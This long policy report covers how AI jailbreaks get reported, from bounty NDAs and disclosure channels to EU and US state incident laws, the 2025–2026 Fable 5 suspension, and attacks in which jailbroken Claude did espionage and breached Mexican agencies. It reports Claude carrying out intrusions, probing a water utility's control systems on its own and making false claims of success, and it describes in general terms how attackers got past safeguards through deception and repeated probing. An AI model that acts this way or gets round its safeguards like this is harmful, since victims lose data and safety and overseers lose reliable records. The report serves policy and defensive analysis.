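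The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but the argument is plausible. American aviation keeps separate channels for much the same reason. However, if developers tell only one another about a dangerous jailbreak, the government may not hear of it until someone has used it.

In the EU, a Forum member that has signed the Code of Practice might have to update its Model Report for the AI Office if it learns from a rival about a universal jailbreak that also works on its own model. The member could avoid that duty by not asking rivals about jailbreaks, which is the kind of reluctance the Forum fears.

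### Earlier commitments and company frameworks

The accord had two predecessors. In 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and four large technology companies, promised the White House that they would do security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for frontier AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki.

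Promises in these frameworks now carry more legal weight than the accord because California requires large developers to follow their frameworks. New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027.

In 2025, Anthropic's framework promised governments little about failed safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies, found no system at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, but it did find a promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, one of the safety levels in the company's policy. Because that notice depends on the protections a model needs, it is due even if they work, and a later jailbreak would not require a second notice.

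Google DeepMind's wording came closer to covering jailbreaks. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* cites a passage on government notification in version 2.0 of the company's framework. The passage concerns models that reach a "Critical Capability Level", a threshold for dangerous abilities, and pose an unmitigated risk. A universal jailbreak could show that the company had not mitigated a risk it thought it had. On that reading, the passage could apply before anyone had misused the jailbreak, although Google DeepMind itself would decide whether its safeguards still sufficed. Companies revise these frameworks, so their current commitments may differ from those of 2025.

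According to the same edition, China's 2023 measures on generative AI legally require providers that detect illegal content or misuse of a model to stop it promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities. A jailbreak could therefore be reportable in China once someone misuses it, even if no damage follows, but one that a tester finds and nobody misuses probably would not be reportable.

### How outside researchers report jailbreaks

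These commitments bind companies, but outside researchers find many jailbreaks. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both pay for some findings through bounty programs, which require a non-disclosure agreement.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|
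| OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Nothing without consent; the NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's bounty for the same weapons | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic; the finder may also tell other affected developers |
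| Disclosure programs at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), where they exist | Nobody, for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |

Anthropic's cyber program runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and pays nothing. Anthropic announced the program when it re-released Fable 5, together with a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. It also published a list of what the model's classifiers should block. Writing malware is in the most serious category. Finding software flaws that other tools can already find is of little concern, although the classifiers still block a large fraction of such requests as a safety margin. Researchers can use the list to judge in advance whether getting past a block matters.

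Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The programs may also differ because a company can often repair a software flaw once it knows about it, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after they leak. But this justifies keeping the instructions secret, not hiding that a jailbreak exists.

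The developers that exclude jailbreaks limit their programs to conventional security problems, such as theft of company data or access to other users' accounts. Google says it excludes them because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgment and cannot describe how they produced it. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, but tells users that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason for the exclusion, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

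SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but a finder can't know whether it is safe to publish without a substantive reply.

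A newer route is independent of the companies' own programs. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to the CERT Coordination Center. The center has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It works with the affected companies on a fix, arranges a period of secrecy in the meantime, and then helps publish the finding, so no company can suppress a report indefinitely.

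FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to cooperate. The center's method also suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. A software company can usually release a patch and tell its customers to install it, but an AI developer may block one version of a jailbreak while close variants still work. This can make it hard to decide when the period of secrecy should end.

### The dispute over secrecy

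Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it the same day. Publishing the answers it produced may also be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum says companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the first of these reasons, but they argue that the current agreements go well beyond what it justifies and protect companies' reputations more than the public. In conventional cybersecurity, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months and could tell other affected parties during that time. The AI bounties set no time limit on secrecy.

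A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on a competitor's model. The company might use this to defend lasting secrecy, but it also means the competitor needs to know about the jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether someone who has signed one of these agreements may tell a second developer.

Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave found that companies disputed the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and would not guarantee action. Gleave is not neutral, since FAR.AI would probably benefit from a more open system, but the restrictive wording of the agreements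 is evidence independent of Gleave's account.

Researchers without such contacts face greater risks. Deliberately seeking harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and companies' legal protection for security researchers may not apply where a program excludes jailbreaks. Some researchers publish their findings on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

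Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- NDAs that still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them tell governments and other affected developers
- published criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover both weapons and cyber jailbreaks
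- regular sharing of jailbreak data and defenses between companies.

The third change responds to bounties that have run for only a month or two and covered only particular products or types of attack. Work on the second change has begun with Anthropic's draft scale and a proposal from another group. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system modeled on one for software vulnerabilities.

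In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports, grade them by one standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help finders publish and pay them from a developer-supported fund. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

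Unlike the American laws, a clearinghouse of this kind would give governments early notice of dangerous jailbreaks that have harmed nobody. It also wouldn't rely on developers to report their own failures. But it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so a break-in could be worse than a leak from any single company. It would also need developers to accept its grades, and some won't yet accept jailbreak reports at all.

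### Whether a finder may tell a government

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty agreements indefinitely prevent finders from telling governments about a jailbreak, and the wording they quote supports this. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing jailbreaks "outside of the Program without express consent", which on its face includes disclosure to a regulator. OpenAI's terms put all findings under the NDA. A finder can ask for permission, and a developer might be embarrassed to refuse, but the quoted terms don't oblige it to agree.

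The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover employees, so they are unlikely to help a bounty hunter who works from home for an occasional payment.

A court might refuse, on grounds of public policy, to enforce an NDA against someone who had warned the authorities about a serious danger. That argument would be easier to make if a criminal had already used the jailbreak than if the finder had only shown that it worked. In either case, the finder would have to risk a lawsuit without knowing whether the court would accept the argument.

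An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak independently can still report it to a government body such as Cal OES. A bounty program's terms may remove that option, so they are worth reading before joining. The quoted restrictions apply to participants but leave the developer free to pass a finding on. If participants must keep a finding confidential, the government depends on the developer to report a weakness in its own model.

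### Whether an outside report starts a legal clock

A report that describes a jailbreak but no harm doesn't start the deadline for an incident report in the EU or in the three American states, because no reportable incident has occurred. It can still affect the developer's other duties, such as updating an EU Model Report or, in California, avoiding misleading claims about its safeguards.

The position changes when an outsider sends evidence of a qualifying harm.

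*Example: two emails from a researcher*

*On March 1, 2027, a researcher emails a large developer about a universal jailbreak that produces expert advice on nerve agents. No incident deadline starts. On March 10, the researcher sends records showing that an attacker used the jailbreak in an attack that seriously injured 60 people. The developer's safety team reads the email that day and finds the records convincing. Its reports are due in New York and Illinois by March 13 and in California by March 25.*

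When the deadlines start to run is harder to determine if no one opens the second email. The deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and the developer could argue that it learned nothing from a message no employee had opened. A regulator could reply that a company that tells the public to send safety reports to an address is responsible for reading them.

The regulator's argument is better, particularly against a developer that has signed the Code and so promised to look for incidents and tell users how to report them. But the wording of the deadlines doesn't settle the question, and an automated reply proves only that the message arrived. A developer that fears liability may even prefer to leave such messages unanswered. Legislators could remove that advantage by starting the reporting period when credible evidence of an incident reaches an address the developer has published for safety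 reports.

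## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw a public AI model because of a jailbreak that no one has shown harmed anyone. Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and acted under export-control law rather than the laws on AI incidents.

### From the release to the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's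 Fable*, 2026).

Testers had already found weaknesses. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card reported that the UK AI Security Institute had within hours built a jailbreak for single exchanges, and within days had extended it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 then found another bypass, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day. The Financial Times, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, instead put Jassy's conversation with officials on Friday and said it concerned frontier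 models in general. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In every account, the models were still online when the order came.

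A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the requirement meant the model could not stay available.

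### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. On June 26, Commerce let Mythos 5 return to a list of government-approved organizations and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the controls.

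Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A less capable model answers the requests it blocks.

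### What the jailbreak unlocked

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

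Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. In an account the firm published, Moussouris says the test code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems but did related programming work on the same code. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report but is not paying for the appraisal, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

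Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and its descriptions changed. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned only a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its June 30 account mentioned the exploit code but still described the work as routine and defensive. Yet Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development as a high-risk use. Its better argument is that the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift, because other public models would do the same work without a jailbreak.

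The published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Sacks was concerned that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so a failure of the guardrails exposes Mythos. A bypass that researchers tried on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Mowshowitz, who thinks the jailbreak was harmless, suggests testing whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 can find an exploitable flaw in real, unpatched software that Mythos found but weaker models missed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither side has published such a test.

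The government has published less than Anthropic has. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has not publicly identified one.

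The dispute was mainly about whether a narrow bypass is serious when the model is unusually capable. Anthropic judged the seriousness by what the researchers had obtained, while Sacks judged it by what they might have obtained. Officials never publicly claimed that the jailbreak was universal.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Such concerns would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though a failure of Fable 5's safeguards did not make Mythos 5 more accessible.

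### Whether anyone had to report it

The bypass worked on a released model, but there is no public evidence that anyone misused it, and probably nobody did. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) is therefore labelled an "AI hazard".

The jailbreak was not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, nobody took the model's weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and no catastrophic risk materialized.

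If the jailbreak had led to a disaster, Anthropic's main argument about severity would have been weaker under SB 53 than it was in public. Anthropic could have used the statute's exclusion for public information to argue that some of the flaws were already public, but the exclusion would not have covered GPT-5.5's ability to find them.

SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk probably did not help the state either. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the discovery of a narrow one did not make those statements false. A company that had advertised its model as impossible to jailbreak would have been in a worse position.

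The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. New York's original, wider definition would probably not have covered the jailbreak, because it did not count cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help as critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered such attacks if they were large enough, but Anthropic could have argued that a bypass with no uplift did not increase the risk of such an attack.

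The EU's duty to report serious incidents already applied to new models, but the jailbreak had caused none of the listed harms. The researchers got unwanted answers from the model without breaking into Anthropic's systems, so the jailbreak was not a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense either.

Whether Anthropic had to update its Model Report is less clear. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so it had to consider whether the jailbreak materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The case it made publicly allowed for narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and catch misuse through monitoring. One narrow bypass with no uplift fits those assumptions, so an update was probably not required.

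The answer would change if the confidential Model Report contained a stronger promise, for example that the classifiers would block all exploit writing, or if the same technique had worked on the difficult software flaws in Mowshowitz's proposed test. The UK institute's pre-release findings are a separate matter, and belonged in the original Model Report if they were relevant to the model's systemic risks.

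No formal incident report about the jailbreak is on public record in California or the EU. This proves little, because both systems keep reports confidential, but it is consistent with the law. These laws did not require Amazon to report the flaw to a regulator, because it had only found it.

The European Commission's public response was mostly about access. A spokesperson acknowledged serious cybersecurity concerns but said measures taken in response should not be discriminatory (Euronews, 2026). Brussels then held talks with the White House about restoring access, including for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

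### A trade law with no incident threshold

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

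These powers require only a risk, so the government did not have to show that anyone had misused the model or suffered harm. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce could therefore shut down a model over a jailbreak far too minor to require a report in California.

Commerce's legal authority to issue the order is doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 online sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to count this as a release of the model's technology, and notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The cited rule also applies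 only to particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal basis more plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could contain such information if it helped someone build a cyberattack tool. This theory fits a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on all foreign use. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

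An Anthropic customer challenged the order in court on June 23. Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to Lutnick to ask what evidence Commerce had required, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The text of an incident law would normally settle at least some of these questions.

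### The case for the government's action

On June 12, officials could not be sure how far the bypass reached, and hundreds of millions of people could use the model. If the technique had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, attackers might have exploited it within hours, and a shutdown after the first serious attack would have come too late. The warning also came from a company that had the expertise to judge it and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

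The government says it asked for a fix first. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the order, also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. Anthropic blocked the technique in less than three weeks, so the request was possible to meet if it concerned only that technique.

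Export controls are also more relevant to the problem than they may seem. The export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that they have always covered intangible technology and software. A frontier model also has both civilian and military uses. Congress had given the government no power designed specifically for suspending an unsafe model.

### The case against it

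According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted that Anthropic's guardrails be impossible to bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical remedy. Anthropic argued that applying the standard behind the order across the industry would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models. Commerce eventually settled for much less than perfect guardrails.

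Moussouris argues that the behavior cannot meaningfully be fixed, because defenders need the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's new classifier does block this one technique, but it also causes more refusals during ordinary coding, which supports the point about defenders' needs.

More than a hundred security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the effort. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that the problem existed in other leading models. They called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. An administration official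 replied that the other models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set, so they were not a national security threat. That is a reason to worry more about a bypass of Fable 5, but it does not show that this bypass reached the dangerous abilities.

The order was also poorly targeted. It took Mythos 5 away from organizations using it to repair their own software, and it barred some Anthropic employees who might have been needed to fix the safeguards. A patch, closer monitoring or a temporary block on cybersecurity work would have been less drastic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a graded system in which a narrow jailbreak leads to a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat leads to an emergency order. An independent agency would check urgent claims within 72 hours and publish a written determination within 30 days.

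Rasser's deeper objection is that one company's private, unvalidated report to a cabinet secretary determined what everyone else could use. Amazon may well have acted in good faith, but outsiders had no way to tell. CNAS similarly wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that reproduces a reported jailbreak, tests it on other companies' models and grades its severity before the government responds.

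A pause of a few days was defensible given what officials could have known on June 12. Eighteen days of export controls are much harder to justify, because checking whether weaker models could do the same work should not have taken that long.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic promised to investigate "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" quickly and notify the appropriate government counterparts. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so the government can test them independently. The promise goes further than SB 53 because it covers a jailbreak that nobody has misused. But it is voluntary, sets no deadline, and leaves Anthropic to decide what is significant, and by the company's assessment, the Amazon jailbreak might not have qualified.

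Other developers made no such promise as part of the settlement, but they have a new reason to report bypasses to the government. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government can restrict the spread of their models if they don't join its voluntary review of new models. No statute requires a developer to tell the government about a serious bypass, but it would be wise to do so before a business partner does.

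## Jailbroken models used in real attacks

Nobody is known to have misused the Fable 5 jailbreak. In other cases, attackers got past a model's safeguards and used it to steal data from companies and governments. Even these attacks don't meet the American definitions of a reportable incident, based on the facts made public so far. In the EU, whether they are reportable depends mainly on how the law treats data theft.

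### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation using Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

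The operators got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including searching networks for weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. Humans chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to start an attack and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

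Over the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after it detected the campaign.

California's SB 53 did not apply because it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's reporting duty had begun six weeks before the detection, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The duty may not have covered the model, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models and Anthropic's report doesn't name the version of Claude.

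### The same campaign under today's law

If the same campaign happened now, both laws would be in force. The table shows what the campaign would lack to count as each kind of reportable event, based on the facts Anthropic published.

| Reportable event | Missing fact |
|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Any death or illness |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Any disruption; the attackers were collecting intelligence |
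| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Confirmation that the stolen data included personal data protected by EU law |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Evidence of a serious loss |
| California: access to model weights that results in death or injury | Access to the weights, and any death or injury |
| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an attack without meaningful human oversight |
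| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | Any death or injury, and probably the loss of control |
| California: a model deceiving its developer | Deception aimed at Anthropic |

Infringement of fundamental rights is the easiest of the EU harms to establish. Claude extracted user credentials and account details from some victims. If one of those victims was a European company, the data probably included personal data under EU law. Anthropic hasn't published the victims' names, but it knew enough to notify them, so it could have checked whether any were European.

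For a signatory of the Code of Practice such as Anthropic, the five-day deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" matters more. Under the Code's glossary, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a term covers at least the examples given for it, which in this case are cyberattacks. Successful break-ins at government agencies and major technology companies are surely serious, so the only remaining issue is the conflict with the Act's narrower list of harms.

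Anthropic's investigation also took longer than the five days allowed for an initial report. If the company had found evidence of a successful intrusion on the third day, its report would have been due on the eighth, two days before the investigation ended.

The failed attacks on the other targets would count as near misses and could require an update to the Model Report. Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that how quickly they did so "at scale" had stood out. A signatory surprised in this way has some reason to think its earlier risk assessment was inaccurate.

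California's statute defines property to include intangible property (copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), so the value of stolen trade secrets could count toward its $1 billion damage threshold. But the damage must come from a single incident, and the intrusions hit separate organizations.

Even if the loss were large enough, there would still be the question of whether humans meaningfully supervised the attack. Anthropic's report calls the campaign a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but it also describes humans authorizing each escalation. Approving an attack and choosing what to steal probably amounts to meaningful supervision, even if it takes only a few minutes.

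During the campaign, Claude misled the attackers by claiming to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work and by presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic treats these as hallucinations, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. Even if these counted as deception, SB 53 covers only deception against the developer. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws.

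### The Mexican government breaches

Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single hacker used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an Anthropic representative confirmed the hacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked.

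The figures come from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that published them on the day it announced $61 million in funding and had a commercial reason to make its findings sound dramatic. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected. But the misuse itself is well supported. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attacks, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

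One target was the water utility serving Monterrey. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude identified one server on its own as a possible route to the systems that control the water supply, and tried to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker reached those systems.

SB 53 was in force for most of this campaign, but nothing public suggests that it required a report. There were no known casualties, no estimate put the damage near $1 billion, and a human was directing the work.

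The EU's list of harms also fits this case badly. The utility's control systems were not disrupted, and EU data protection law probably doesn't cover Mexican agencies' records about Mexican taxpayers. The list may therefore exclude a theft involving 195 million taxpayer records but include a much smaller one from a European clinic. The wording of the Code's five-day rule has no such geographical limit, so Anthropic probably should have told the AI Office. The OECD's public monitor does include the theft, in the entry *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026).

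### Attacks that came closer to the thresholds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two cases that are harder to classify under the definitions. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and the software companies that serve them. The activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and the records included people's political opinions.

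EU data protection law gives political opinions extra protection, so this theft very likely infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the victims were in the EU, the theft is the clearest candidate among these cases for a serious incident. The Code's reporting deadline for this kind of harm is 15 days, or five if the theft also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The other case bears on California's rule about a single incident. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Because every loss came through the same break-in, a court could plausibly add the losses together. It would also be easier to argue that nobody was meaningfully supervising the attack, since humans did so little. But Anthropic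 gives no estimate of the damage, and losses would have to average about $5 million per customer to reach $1 billion.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its accounts of these two cases how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards. The attackers may not always have needed a jailbreak, since fixing faulty code can look like ordinary work whatever the code is for. Whether they used one doesn't affect the EU reporting duty, because a serious incident is defined by the harm, not by how the user got the model's help.

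There is no public record of a report under an AI law for the 2025 campaign, the Mexican breaches or either of these cases, though confidential reports may exist. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which does not necessarily mean it filed a formal incident report.

A duty to report all misuse would produce far more filings. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cyber misuse rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Many of those bans probably involved no successful attack.

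### Whether the model materially contributed

Once harm has occurred, the developer must judge whether its model led to it, for the EU, or materially contributed to it, for California.

The share of the work a model did is a poor guide to how much difference it made. Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands in the Mexican attacks, less than its share of the tactical work in GTG-1002's 2025 campaign. But GTG-1002 was well resourced and might have managed without Claude by using more people. A lone hacker would have had much more trouble breaking into nine agencies unaided, so Claude may have made a bigger difference in Mexico.

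Dragos found that the Mexican attacks relied on well-known techniques and that the AI models added no new abilities specific to industrial systems. But the models made the work faster, because Claude could build and improve tools in hours instead of the usual days or weeks. If that speed allowed one person to attack many agencies before their defenders could respond, a developer would have a weak argument that doing familiar work faster is not a material contribution.

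It is weaker still for the water utility. The hacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and had not set out to attack one. Claude identified the target and worked out a possible way in. If the attack had succeeded, it would be hard to deny that Claude had contributed materially.

SB 53's exclusion for public information would help the developer very little. It covers information that a model outputs, such as an explanation of a known technique, but in Mexico Claude also carried out the intrusions.

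OpenAI's models may also have contributed to the attack. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules, but Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and organized it in Spanish. If Dragos is right, both developers might have to report the attack, even though each had seen only part of it, because the EU and California tests are not limited to the model that contributed most.

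In its September report, Anthropic measures uplift by comparing the speed, scale and depth of the harm caused with AI to those of the harm that would have occurred without it. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the attack that would have happened without the model, and the developer is assessing its own product. For signatories of the Code, a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if the model's exact contribution is uncertain.

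### Harm on someone else's systems

A developer usually sees little of the damage from an attack that uses its model. It can see somewhat more when the model acts as an agent, because its own records can include the commands the model issued and the results that came back. Such records helped Anthropic map the 2025 campaign.

Those records can be wrong, though. Claude's false claims of success could mislead an investigator as well as the attacker, so a log entry reporting a working password does not prove a break-in. The records also stop when the attacker stops using the model. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. If one of those teams had shut down a chemical plant six months later without using Claude, Anthropic might never have learned that its model had helped them get in.

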